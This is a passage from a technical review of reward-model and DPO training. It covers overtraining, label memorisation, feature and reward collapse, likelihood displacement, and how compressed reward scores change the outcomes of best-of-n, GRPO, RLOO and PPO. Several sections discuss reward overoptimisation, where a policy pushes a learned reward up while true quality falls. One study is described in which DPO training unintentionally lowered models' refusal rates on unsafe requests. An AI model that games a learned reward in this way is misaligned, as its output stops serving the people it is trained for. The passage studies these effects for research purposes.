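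Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse how such conflicts depend on the features. They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss possible for a predictor that knows how often people prefer each response to each other one. The difference is exactly the sum of two terms. The embedding loss comes from responses that have the same features, which the model has to treat alike. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the features still capture but no single score can reproduce.

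In their example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two to one. Predicting those odds would give a loss of 0.637, while equal scores give 0.693, an excess of about 0.057 per comparison. If the features distinguish all three responses, the whole excess is agreement cost. If A and C share the same features, the conflict can't be detected from the features, because B beats C as often as it loses to A. The same 0.057 then counts as embedding loss, although the scores are no better.

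Dong and colleagues also measured both terms on synthetic data and on human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses. As the number of feature dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. The trade-off alone can't explain that minimum. If richer features separate everything that poorer ones did, an unrestricted reward head can reproduce the old scores, so the best achievable loss can't rise. Some other limit, such as a restriction on the scores or incomplete fitting, must have contributed.

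Dong and colleagues consider rounds in which developers fit the features and the reward together, then shift the data towards high-scoring responses. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next. The data stop shifting only when all the remaining responses have the same score, because any difference would cause another shift. This doesn't show that ordinary reward-model training leads to collapse, because the scores become equal through changes in the responses, and ordinary training uses a fixed set of comparisons. Equal scores needn't be a failure either, since they also occur when only the best response is left.

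### How long developers train

OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model for a single epoch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that more epochs quickly led to overfitting, with an obvious rise in validation loss, while changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference. The model overfitted even within one epoch when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, because a single response could then contribute to as many as eight separate updates. They solved this by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update.

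Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes reward models that memorised so heavily that a second epoch on the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance". "Collapse" here refers only to performance, not to features. Cohere instead trained in two stages on different data, first for one epoch on about four million lower-quality pairs and then on about 350,000 better ones.

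*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* also trains every model for one epoch, including one with 32 billion parameters. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes 120 reward models trained for one, two or three epochs. Eight of the 18 best models, one for each combination of base model and training data, had trained for two epochs. Several reward models trained for more than one epoch also worked well in policy training. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias, most of the reward models trained for one or two epochs, and accuracy on held-out pairs didn't fall significantly even after five.

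These results may disagree partly because the teams measured different things. The InstructGPT result concerns validation loss, which a few confident mistakes can raise sharply, while the five-epoch result concerns accuracy. Neither measure reliably predicts how well a policy will perform. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes small reward models trained for five epochs. The model with the highest validation loss did not suffer from overoptimisation, but others with lower losses did. In overoptimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

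Label quality probably matters too. *RewardBench 2* used 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o and 80,000 from a curated collection. One judge is likely to be more consistent than a pool of people, which would leave fewer contradictory labels to memorise in a second epoch.

Curation went much further for the Skywork reward models that Puri and Prakash later retrained. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million. In the large-scale stage, they kept a pair without relabelling if their best reward model gave the pair's label a probability above 50%, and sent the others to language-model judges. Another filter kept a pair if a reward model trained only on human-verified labels agreed with the label and either the judges or the best reward model also agreed.

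These filters remove many of the labels that a reward model would otherwise have to memorise, so it could reach a low loss on the remaining pairs by learning general rules. Liu and colleagues also found that many of the discarded labels were the wrong way round. When they flipped the labels on pairs from the discarded pool and added those pairs to the training data, the average score of their largest Llama model across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

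Near-zero loss may therefore not require many epochs. On Puri and Prakash's pairs of sound and harmful answers, the original Llama model from this series had an average margin of 37 and never preferred the harmful answer. It had not seen those pairs in training, yet its loss on them must have been close to zero. The sceptic's claim that reward models never reach near-zero loss is wrong for obvious comparisons like these. The claim is more plausible for contested comparisons, since the same model picks the response that people preferred only 77.3% of the time on a benchmark of real human choices.

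Low loss still doesn't imply long training. The final Skywork runs used batches of 10,240 pairs, so one pass over the data took only about 2,500 updates. That leaves weight decay little time to remove variation from the features.

### What 25 reward models memorised

The most direct evidence on memorisation comes from Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They used two collections of conversations between people and chatbots, PRISM and COMMUNITY. PRISM has about 58,000 comparisons, and its opening responses come from 21 language models. COMMUNITY has about 137,000 comparisons, and a single model wrote all its responses. For each collection, they trained 25 copies of the same reward model, each on a different subset, so that every comparison was in the training data of 20 copies and absent from that of the other five.

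This design allows a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For each comparison, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{chosen beats rejected}) \mid \text{pair in training}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{chosen beats rejected}) \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

If models trained on a pair give its label an average probability of 0.95, and models not trained on it give 0.55, the pair scores 0.40. A pair with averages of 0.98 and 0.95 scores 0.03, because models not trained on it could predict its label from other data. Verhoeven and colleagues split the data by user, so each person's choices were either all in a model's training data or all held out.

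A Llama model with one billion parameters was trained for three epochs, using LoRA matrices equal to about 2% of its weights. Validation loss and accuracy were best after the first epoch. By the end of the third, held-out accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY.

The training loss fell in steps, dropping sharply at the start of each new epoch. This is a typical sign of memorisation. If the model were learning only general rules, the loss would not drop sharply when a new epoch began, because the rules would apply equally well to pairs it had and hadn't seen. The steps continued in five runs of ten epochs, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised all its training data.

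The size of the gradient also jumped at the first few epoch boundaries, which is surprising because the loss was falling. The analysis by Xie and colleagues suggests that the features of the two responses in a pair could have moved further apart. The jump is therefore some evidence against features contracting together, although a few badly fitted pairs in each batch could also have caused it.

Most pairs had high probabilities whether or not a model had trained on them, and strong counterfactual memorisation was rare. To find out which pairs needed memorising, the researchers annotated each response with 84 properties, such as length, politeness and signs of refusal, and added information about users and models. They then trained a small network to predict the probabilities from differences in these properties. The table gives the average influence of some groups of properties; larger numbers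 mean a stronger influence.

| Dataset and property | Probability after training on the pair | Probability when held out | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM: strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM: length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| COMMUNITY: strength of preference | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
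| COMMUNITY: who the user was | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| COMMUNITY: length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Model identity mattered most in PRISM. The reward models were never given the name of the model that wrote a response, but they learned to favour the styles of models that users generally liked. When a user preferred a response from an unpopular model, the reward models usually had to memorise that choice. They also learned other shortcuts. On new pairs, they tended to favour responses that were longer or complied with the request, so they had to memorise cases in which people preferred a brief answer or a refusal. In COMMUNITY, they memorised choices by users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users came from a second round of recruitment, which suggests that the models had learned patterns created by the way the researchers built the dataset.

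The finding about strong preferences is harder to interpret. The more strongly a user preferred one response, the higher the probability the reward model assigned to it after training, but in PRISM the probability on held-out pairs hardly changed. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. They think a good reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and save memorisation for subtle ones. They suggest that the reward model instead lowers its loss by widening the margins of easy pairs.

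People found these pairs easy to label, but the held-out results suggest that they were not much easier than other pairs for the PRISM models. The widening-margin explanation also has a weakness, because the gradient on a pair shrinks once its margin is large. Another explanation is feature distance. Two responses that provoke a strong preference probably differ in many ways, so their features start far apart. Xie and colleagues showed that such pairs get larger gradients, so the network would learn their labels sooner, whether or not it had a general rule for them.

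The training loss for PRISM included the strength of the user's preference, so some of the connection may come from the loss itself. COMMUNITY has no ratings of preference strength, so the researchers estimated it from prompts that several users had answered. Where those users disagreed, the training data contain conflicting labels for the same pair, and no model can fit them all. Contested pairs may have had lower probabilities for that reason alone.

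Repeating the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with slightly more memorisation. Earlier research indicates that training all the weights would increase memorisation further. The estimates for single pairs are noisy because only five models were trained without each pair. The analysis also shows only associations, not causes.

### Softer labels

An ordinary label tells the model that the chosen response should win with a probability of 1. A soft label replaces the 1 with a smaller target, $t$, and the loss becomes

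$$-t\log\sigma(m)-(1-t)\log\sigma(-m).$$

This loss is lowest at a margin of $m=\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$, and its gradient reverses if the margin exceeds that value. Cohere used a target of 0.999 for its most reliable labels and 0.5 for its most reliable ties. These targets put the minimum at margins of 6.9 and 0.

Soft labels stop margins from growing without limit, but don't necessarily make the margins more varied. If every pair has a target of 0.999, every pair has the same best margin, just as in the theories of collapse. Targets that differ from pair to pair do more to vary the margins. Cohere derived some of its labels from the strength of people's preferences and others from ensembles of models.

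Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use the reward model to soften the labels as it trains. They attribute overfitting to comparisons that appear too rarely in the data. Suppose that response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares 1 with 2 a thousand times but 1 with 3 only once. Response 1 should beat response 3 about 73% of the time, so there is about a 27% chance that their only comparison favours response 3. If it does, full training drives the score of response 3 infinitely far above that of response 1, and a policy that maximises the learned reward will choose response 3.

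Stopping early largely avoids this. If all the scores start out equal, a single gradient step changes each one in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Response 1 would typically have about 731 wins and 269 losses against response 2, plus the unlucky loss to response 3, for a total of +461. Response 3 has a total of +1. Response 1 therefore comes out on top, even though it lost its only comparison with response 3. This may help to explain why one epoch so often works well. But one step also leaves the scores far from their true values, and the method aims to allow longer training without the overfitting. It repeats two steps in every epoch:

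1. Update the reward model on the current labels, which start at 1 for the recorded winner.
2. Move each label part of the way towards the model's own prediction, using $y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y+\beta\,\sigma(m)$. Here $\beta$ sets how fast the labels change and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.

In their experiments with language models, Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.7. Suppose that after one epoch an unusual pair has a margin of only 0.1, which implies a 52% chance that the preferred response wins. Its label drops from 1 to about 0.67. A pair that resembles many others might have a margin of 2, or an 88% chance, and its label drops only to 0.92. In the next epoch, the unusual pair has less effect on the model, so its margin grows little and its label falls again. The original human label has a weight of only 9% after two epochs and 3% after three.

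A short new calculation gives the result for a pair whose responses appear in no other comparison, if each response has its own freely adjustable score. With small steps, the label falls by a fixed amount, $k$, for each unit that the margin, $m$, rises. The label and margin stop changing when $\sigma(m)+km=1$. The margin ends at about 1.6 for $k=0.1$, 0.4 for $k=1$, and 0.05 for $k=10$. Minimising the loss no longer requires an infinite margin, but for a given $k$ every isolated pair still ends up with the same margin. These margins can differ only through what the network has learned from similar pairs.

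Zhu and colleagues tested the method on reward models with between 125 million and 3 billion parameters. A larger reward model supplied the labels, so the true preferences were known. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the held-out loss with smoothing kept falling until it levelled off. At the end of each epoch, the researchers returned to the best checkpoint, which may explain part of this stability. Their theoretical guarantee for frequently compared pairs holds only while the labels have barely changed, so the length of training still matters.

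Smoothing treats wrong labels and correct but unusual ones the same way. In the models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained, many of the memorised pairs were exceptions to a shortcut, such as a pair in which a person preferred a good short answer to a long one. A reward model that has learned to favour length would predict the opposite, and smoothing would gradually replace the person's judgement with that prediction.

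### Memorisation and feature collapse

Memorisation explains the early harm from overtraining better than feature collapse does. In the runs by Verhoeven and colleagues, held-out performance was past its peak after one epoch, far earlier than neural collapse appears in classifiers. The probabilities on training pairs also still depended on how strongly people preferred one response, whereas a full two-point collapse would give every pair the same margin.

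If overtraining harms reward models because they memorise label errors, better labels should make extra epochs safer. Even perfect labels wouldn't prevent damage caused by the ranking loss and weight decay. The successful two-epoch models in *RewardBench 2* fit the first explanation, but two epochs are too few to test the second.

Memorisation could nevertheless lead to collapse. A reward model has only one head, so what the network memorises about a pair can affect the score only through a feature difference along $w$. One pair might have an unusually short winner and another a justified refusal. Earlier layers have to tell these cases apart, but at the last layer the chosen response has to lie further along $w$ than the rejected one in both. As the network fits more pairs, a growing share of the variation in the training features could lie along $w$. New responses would lack the memorised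 details, so their features might stay spread out.

The network would then memorise pairs with distant features first, and pairs with nearly identical responses or labels that contradict the general pattern last. Wu and Papyan cite evidence from classifiers that memorising wrong labels makes collapse less complete, which suggests that collapse might never finish on noisy preference data.

The 25-model design could test whether memorisation leads towards collapse. For any comparison, researchers could measure the angle between the feature difference and the reward head in the 20 models that trained on the pair and in the five that didn't. If memorisation does lead towards collapse, the difference should line up with the head more closely in the 20 models, and this effect should be strongest for the pairs with the highest counterfactual memorisation. If the angles are the same and only the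 length of the difference changes, the models are memorising labels without the features collapsing onto a line.

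## Overtraining when the policy is its own reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model. Developers can overtrain this policy too, by repeating the comparisons until the loss is near zero. Any damage then directly affects the model that writes the responses.

### The implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalised objective of ordinary RLHF. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective is

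$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so they sum to one. With $\beta=0.1$, if one response scores 0.2 more than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.

Solving the same equation for the reward gives

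$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the margin. The remaining term is the implicit reward, $\hat r$, and the DPO loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

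This is the Bradley–Terry loss with $\hat r$ in place of $w^\top h$. The policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, so there is no separate reinforcement learning stage. The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the same factor $\sigma(-m)$ as before, multiplied by $\beta$.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can represent any reward function up to an offset for each prompt. But this offset is fixed, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one. Lowering the implicit rewards of both responses in a pair therefore moves probability to responses that nobody compared.

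### What near-zero loss requires

A margin of 5 gives a loss of 0.007. To reach that margin at $\beta=0.1$, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's must increase by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. The loss is the same whether the chosen response's log-probability rises by 10 and the rejected one's falls by 40, or the chosen one's falls by 20 and the rejected one's by 70.

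In a long response, a difference of 50 is a small change per token. Over 182 tokens, it averages about 0.27, a factor of 1.3. In a one-token answer, the same difference nearly eliminates the rejected response. If the chosen token starts at 90%, its probability can rise by a factor of only 1.1, so nearly all of the margin has to come from a fall in the rejected token's probability.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people always prefer one response to another, the best margin is infinite, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability. A larger $\beta$ normally keeps the policy closer to its starting point, but it has no effect in this case.

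People seldom all prefer the same response, but a small sample of their labels is often unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, three labels will all agree about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three possible responses with one label for each pair, and the labels ranked A above B above C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every penalty strength they tried.

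The same problem would affect a policy trained on a separate reward model, because the two methods have the same optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF avoids the problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model and don't fit it fully, which keeps its margins finite. If they are right, overtraining a reward model would remove some of the protection it offers over DPO.

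### A finite target for the margin

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

Here $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as $\beta$ does in DPO. At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's should grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and going further raises the loss. If there are only two responses, both start at 50% and people always prefer the first, then IPO gives the first response 99.3% at $\tau=0.1$, 62% at $\tau=1$ and 51% at $\tau=10$, while DPO gives it 100% at all three strengths.

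IPO still sets a target only for the gap between the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that each response can drift far from the starting model while the gap stays on target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that IPO's solution is unique only if the comparisons cover every response the starting model could give.

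A finite target also makes the margins more uniform, because it is the same for every pair. A short calculation that isn't in the paper extends this to ranked lists. If training uses all the pairs among $n$ ranked responses, the squared error is lowest when their log ratios are evenly spaced, $1/(n\tau)$ apart. With five responses and $\tau=0.1$, the gaps are 2 for every prompt. Song and colleagues described the same reward collapse, but this result doesn't assume bounded scores. IPO therefore keeps margins from growing without limit, but unless labels conflict, it preserves no information about how much better one response is than another.

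### When the chosen response loses probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases in which the chosen responses become less likely on average even though the loss falls. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

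They showed that this can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After fine-tuning the models on the preferred answers, they trained each one with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives average probabilities over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token at the start | At its lowest | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
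|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

A toy example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes". Suppose one number describes how strongly a token expresses agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Each token's raw score is this number times the model's hidden state, plus a constant. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training has to raise the hidden state, which helps "Yes" most. If "No" starts at 90% and the other two at 5% each, raising the hidden state by 2 leaves "No" at 25%, "Never" at 0.2% and "Yes" at 75%. The gap in raw scores between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2, but at $\beta=0.1$ the margin is only 0.2 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598. Catastrophic displacement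 can therefore happen while the loss is still far from zero.

For longer responses, the features at every position matter. Razin and colleagues analysed training with the unconstrained features model, the simplification that theorists use for neural collapse, although here it predicts how probabilities change during training and not the final geometry. From this analysis they derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

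$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\|H_c\|^2.$$

A higher score predicts a larger loss of probability for the chosen response. For example, $H_c=(3,0)$ and $H_r=(2,1)$ give a score of 6 − 9 = −3. A longer rejected response might have $H_r=(5,1)$, which raises the score to 15 − 9 = 6. Length has this effect because the hidden vectors of different responses nearly always have positive inner products in current models. Razin and colleagues therefore also use a version of the score that adjusts for length.

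To test the score, the researchers trained separate models on groups of 512 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with each group covering a different range of CHES scores. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the inner product of their last hidden vectors predicted the loss. A reward model computes its reward from the last hidden vector, so the inner product is a natural measure for reward models, but such a measure can miss the geometry that matters in DPO.

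Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, with each model trained on pairs of its own responses. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B, and it fell similarly on test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training favored one refusal over another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a term that directly rewards the chosen responses' probability also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

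An ordinary reward model is slow to learn to tell similar responses apart because, as Xie and colleagues described, such pairs produce small gradients. A model trained with DPO may learn the difference and still become worse, because training also changes the probabilities of all the other responses.

### Decline within a single epoch

A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always a bad sign. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note that developers usually fine-tune the starting model on the chosen responses before DPO. If that model reproduces their distribution well, the average log ratio of the chosen responses is minus a KL divergence. This average starts at zero and can only fall from there as the policy changes. In their experiments, quality first improved as the average fell and later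 got worse. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses the term "synchronous collapse" for both implicit rewards falling together, which is a collapse in probability rather than in features.

Rafailov and Chittepu's team measured a model's quality by its win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to those in the dataset. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. For each loss they tried seven penalty strengths. As the policy moved further from the starting model, its win rate tended to rise and then fall, as in overoptimisation with a separate reward model. With weak penalties, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after only a quarter of an epoch. IPO was less prone to this decline and showed little or none at the largest size.

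Neither repeated passes over the data nor near-zero loss can explain a decline this early. During the first epoch, every comparison is new to the model, so its loss on each batch is effectively a held-out loss. That loss must stay well above zero, because people agreed only about 73% of the time when comparing such summaries. A DPO policy can therefore deteriorate long before the terminal phase of training. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had any clear relationship with the win rate, so the training statistics gave little warning of the decline.

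Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the ratio of A's probability to B's stays at its starting value, so the policy can give nearly all its probability to C. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. Training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

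### Reliance on particular tokens

An implicit reward can also rank responses from other sources, as an ordinary reward model does. It is often less accurate than a reward model with a linear head, even when both start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses, while a model with a linear head only has to recognise them.

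In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) reject that explanation. They prove that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin of $\delta$ even if the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. If correct responses start with a total probability of $10^{-12}$, the model could reliably distinguish them from incorrect ones and still almost never generate one.

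They confirmed this with the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. Both kinds of reward model fit all the training comparisons. On new comparisons, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%, but the implicit model produced no correct routes.

The researchers' own explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact tokens in a response. When an explicit reward model learns to score one response higher, its scores for responses with similar features tend to rise too. In an implicit model, training raises the probability of particular tokens, so a paraphrase that uses other tokens may get the same reward as before or even a lower one. In tests on six language models with one to eight billion parameters, explicit rewards usually ranked responses more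 accurately when the researchers paraphrased or translated them. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

These experiments didn't vary the length of training, but they suggest that overtrained explicit and implicit reward models would fail on different inputs. An explicit model with compressed features might give nearly the same score to a good response and a flawed copy of it, while an implicit model might give very different scores to two equivalent responses.

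### A shift shared by both responses

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of effective rank in a DPO model trained to near-zero loss. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that preference optimisation makes features point in more similar directions. But its table of effective rank covers only supervised stages, during which effective rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58 of its maximum. The paper also compares stages of training rather than longer and shorter runs of DPO.

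The closest evidence on long training comes from *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), which compared the final hidden vectors before and after preference training at every position in a set of responses. Much of the change was a single shift common to all positions. The average shifts for chosen and rejected responses pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.83 and 0.996. In four runs, adding only this shift to the original model lowered the log-probability of both responses by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by less than 3. A ranking loss therefore does little to stop the shift from growing.

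If the shift grows far enough in the wrong direction, it makes one token score higher than all others at every position. Li and colleagues first saw this in a Llama-2 model trained to rank descriptions of driving decisions. The model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of new lists, but when it generated text, it repeated the meaningless token "textt". Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the failure, while adding random shifts of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the token scores fixed a model that had already failed.

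They then compared several losses on the UltraFeedback pairs. One was SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and does not use the starting model in its loss. In the table, "stopping margin" is the difference per token at which the gradient is almost zero.

| Loss | Passes over the data | Stopping margin per token | Length of shift | Repetitive or empty samples | Wins against starting model |
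|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 3 | 42 | 84 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO | 3 | 2.4 | 114 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO | 9 | 2.4 | 82 | 28% | 6% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 3 | 0.3 | 14 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 9 | 0.3 | 44 | 1% | 66% |

DPO remained stable even after nine passes. Adding a starting model to the per-token loss didn't prevent failure, so Li and colleagues attribute DPO's stability to its low stopping margin per token, which comes from summing over a whole response. The shift tripled in length between three and nine passes, so longer training might still cause problems. These runs also began from a base model without instruction training, which is easy to improve on, so they don't contradict the early declines that Rafailov and colleagues found.

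Across 17 Llama-2 runs with different losses and settings, those with higher held-out ranking accuracy tended to win less often against the base model when a Skywork reward model judged the samples (correlation −0.78).

A shared shift leaves the distances between features unchanged, along with their effective rank after the average is subtracted, so it isn't feature collapse. It can look like collapse, though, because it can shrink the angles between features. For example, if two vectors of length 100 are at right angles, a shared shift of length 300 perpendicular to both reduces the angle between them to 26°. Studies that look for collapse in DPO models by measuring angles should therefore subtract the average first.

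### Scores without a reward head

The argument for two-point or one-line feature collapse assumes a single reward head. In DPO, the vocabulary matrix replaces that head and has a separate row for each token. If both responses are one token long, such as "Yes" and "No", the model predicts them from the same hidden vector, so their features are identical. Training can still increase the margin between them because the two tokens have different rows.

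Longer responses have different hidden vectors after the first token where they differ, but their scores are sums over many positions. The calculation does not require all chosen responses to share a point or all the variation to lie along one direction. When Puri and Prakash trained language models with DPO, the angle between sound and harmful answers even grew. The closest equivalent to neural collapse would be for the hidden vectors that precede the same token to converge. Wu and Papyan measured this convergence in ordinary language models, but whether long preference training strengthens it is unknown.

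The theory's claims about scores apply more directly to DPO. Its margins can also grow without limit, so it can memorise labelling errors as a reward model can. When DPO memorises an error, it changes the probability that the policy writes the affected response, whereas a reward model gives a wrong score to a response that the policy may never write.

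## Whether collapse harms the policy trained on the reward

Developers train a policy on the reward model's scores, so collapsed features can harm the policy only by changing the scores of the responses it writes. The harm also depends on the training method, because some methods use only the order of the scores, while others also use the gaps between them.

For example, a factual question might have one right answer and four wrong ones, with the starting model giving each of the five 20% of the time. The true scores are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). A reward model that spaces every ranked list the same way might instead give (1, 0.82, 0.5, 0.18, 0), one of the patterns the theory of reward collapse predicts. The figures below for this question are new calculations.

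### What each method uses of the score

Best-of-$n$ selection samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. With $n=5$, at least one sample is right 67% of the time, and best-of-5 then selects it under both sets of scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-$n$. But ties do cause harm. If the top two answers tie, as in (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), best-of-5 selects the right answer only 46% of the time.

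Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage raises the probability of a response and a negative one lowers it. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt's offset and dividing by $s$ removes the scale, but the relative spacing remains.

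That spacing can change which answers GRPO reinforces. In a group that contains each of the five answers once, the second-ranked answer, which is wrong, has an advantage of −0.5 with the true scores and +0.85 with the collapsed ones. Training on the collapsed scores would therefore make the policy give this wrong answer more often.

The error corrects itself as the policy improves, because the second-ranked answer has a negative advantage once the group's average score passes 0.82. In a group of four right answers and one second-ranked answer, each right answer has an advantage of 0.5 and the second-ranked answer has −2, with either set of scores. Reward collapse might therefore slow GRPO down more than it changes the final policy. With only two responses per group, the advantages depend only on which response scores higher, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out.

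Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts whose responses get nearly the same score. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) avoids this by using REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group and doesn't divide. This removes the offset in the scores but keeps their scale.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a KL penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy weights each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so dividing all the scores by four has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by four. With the true scores and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy gives the right answer 65% of the time. Dividing the scores by four lowers this to 29%.

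With the collapsed scores and the same $\beta$, the policy gives the right answer 42% of the time and the second-ranked wrong answer 29%. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.21 would bring the right answer back to 65%, but it would also move the policy further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.73 instead of 0.47. The lower penalty would apply to every other prompt too, including open-ended ones for which the original $\beta$ was suitable.

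The table compares the four methods on the factual question. For GRPO and RLOO, it shows advantages in a group that contains each answer once.

| Method | What it uses | Right answer: true, collapsed | Second-ranked answer: true, collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | Order | 67%, 67% | 8%, 25% |
| GRPO | Order, spacing | +2.0, +1.33 | −0.5, +0.85 |
| RLOO | Order, spacing, scale | +1.0, +0.63 | −0.25, +0.40 |
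| KL-penalised optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | Order, spacing, scale | 65%, 42% | 9%, 29% |

### Responses outside the training data

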